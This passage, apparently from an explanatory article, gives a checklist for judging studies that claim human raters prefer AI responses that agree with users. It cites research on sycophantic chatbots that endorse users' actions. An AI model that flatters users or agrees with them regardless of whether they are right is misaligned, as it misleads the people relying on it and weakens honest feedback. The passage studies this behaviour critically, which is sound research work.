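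Constructed preferences cause the most trouble for the four-cell study. A rater with no settled taste for agreement may choose the response that matches the user's opinion simply because the opinion stands out. The resulting gap between 23% and 12% would be real, but it might disappear if the user expressed the same opinion less prominently. Researchers can test this by wording the user's view in two ways. A gap that appears with both wordings, and again several days later, is better evidence of a stable taste.

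Consistent choices alone cannot show that a rater has a taste for agreement, because the rater's understanding of the question can produce the same pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who interpret "helpful" as informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. A rater who always takes it to mean supportive will favour gentle agreement every time, and will seem to have a strong taste for agreement. Researchers can check for this by asking raters what they thought the question meant.

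### A checklist for published claims

A reader can use these questions to assess a claim that raters "prefer" agreement.

1. Was the user wrong? If the researchers did not check, some of the agreement may have been warranted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that much of the preference for agreement in existing data came from such cases.
2. Did the raters know that the user was wrong? If not, rater error could explain the result.
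3. What was the alternative to agreement? In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, while the researchers modified its rival in the live conversations so that it did not. If the rival seems harsh, people may prefer agreement to it without preferring agreement to a fair answer.
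4. Did anything change besides agreement? Naveed and Fain gave their objective chatbot a whole set of instructions, including one to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. Its lower ratings could be a response to any of them.
5. Did anyone choose between responses? Naveed and Fain's participants each used one version and rated it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people tried three chatbots and picked one, which is better evidence of a preference.
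6. Was there a control in which the user stated no view? Without one, noise or a difference in style can look like a taste for agreement.
7. Who gave the ratings? Results from askers may not apply to paid annotators, or the reverse.
8. How many different people and questions were there? Thousands of ratings from a few dozen raters may support only a rough estimate.
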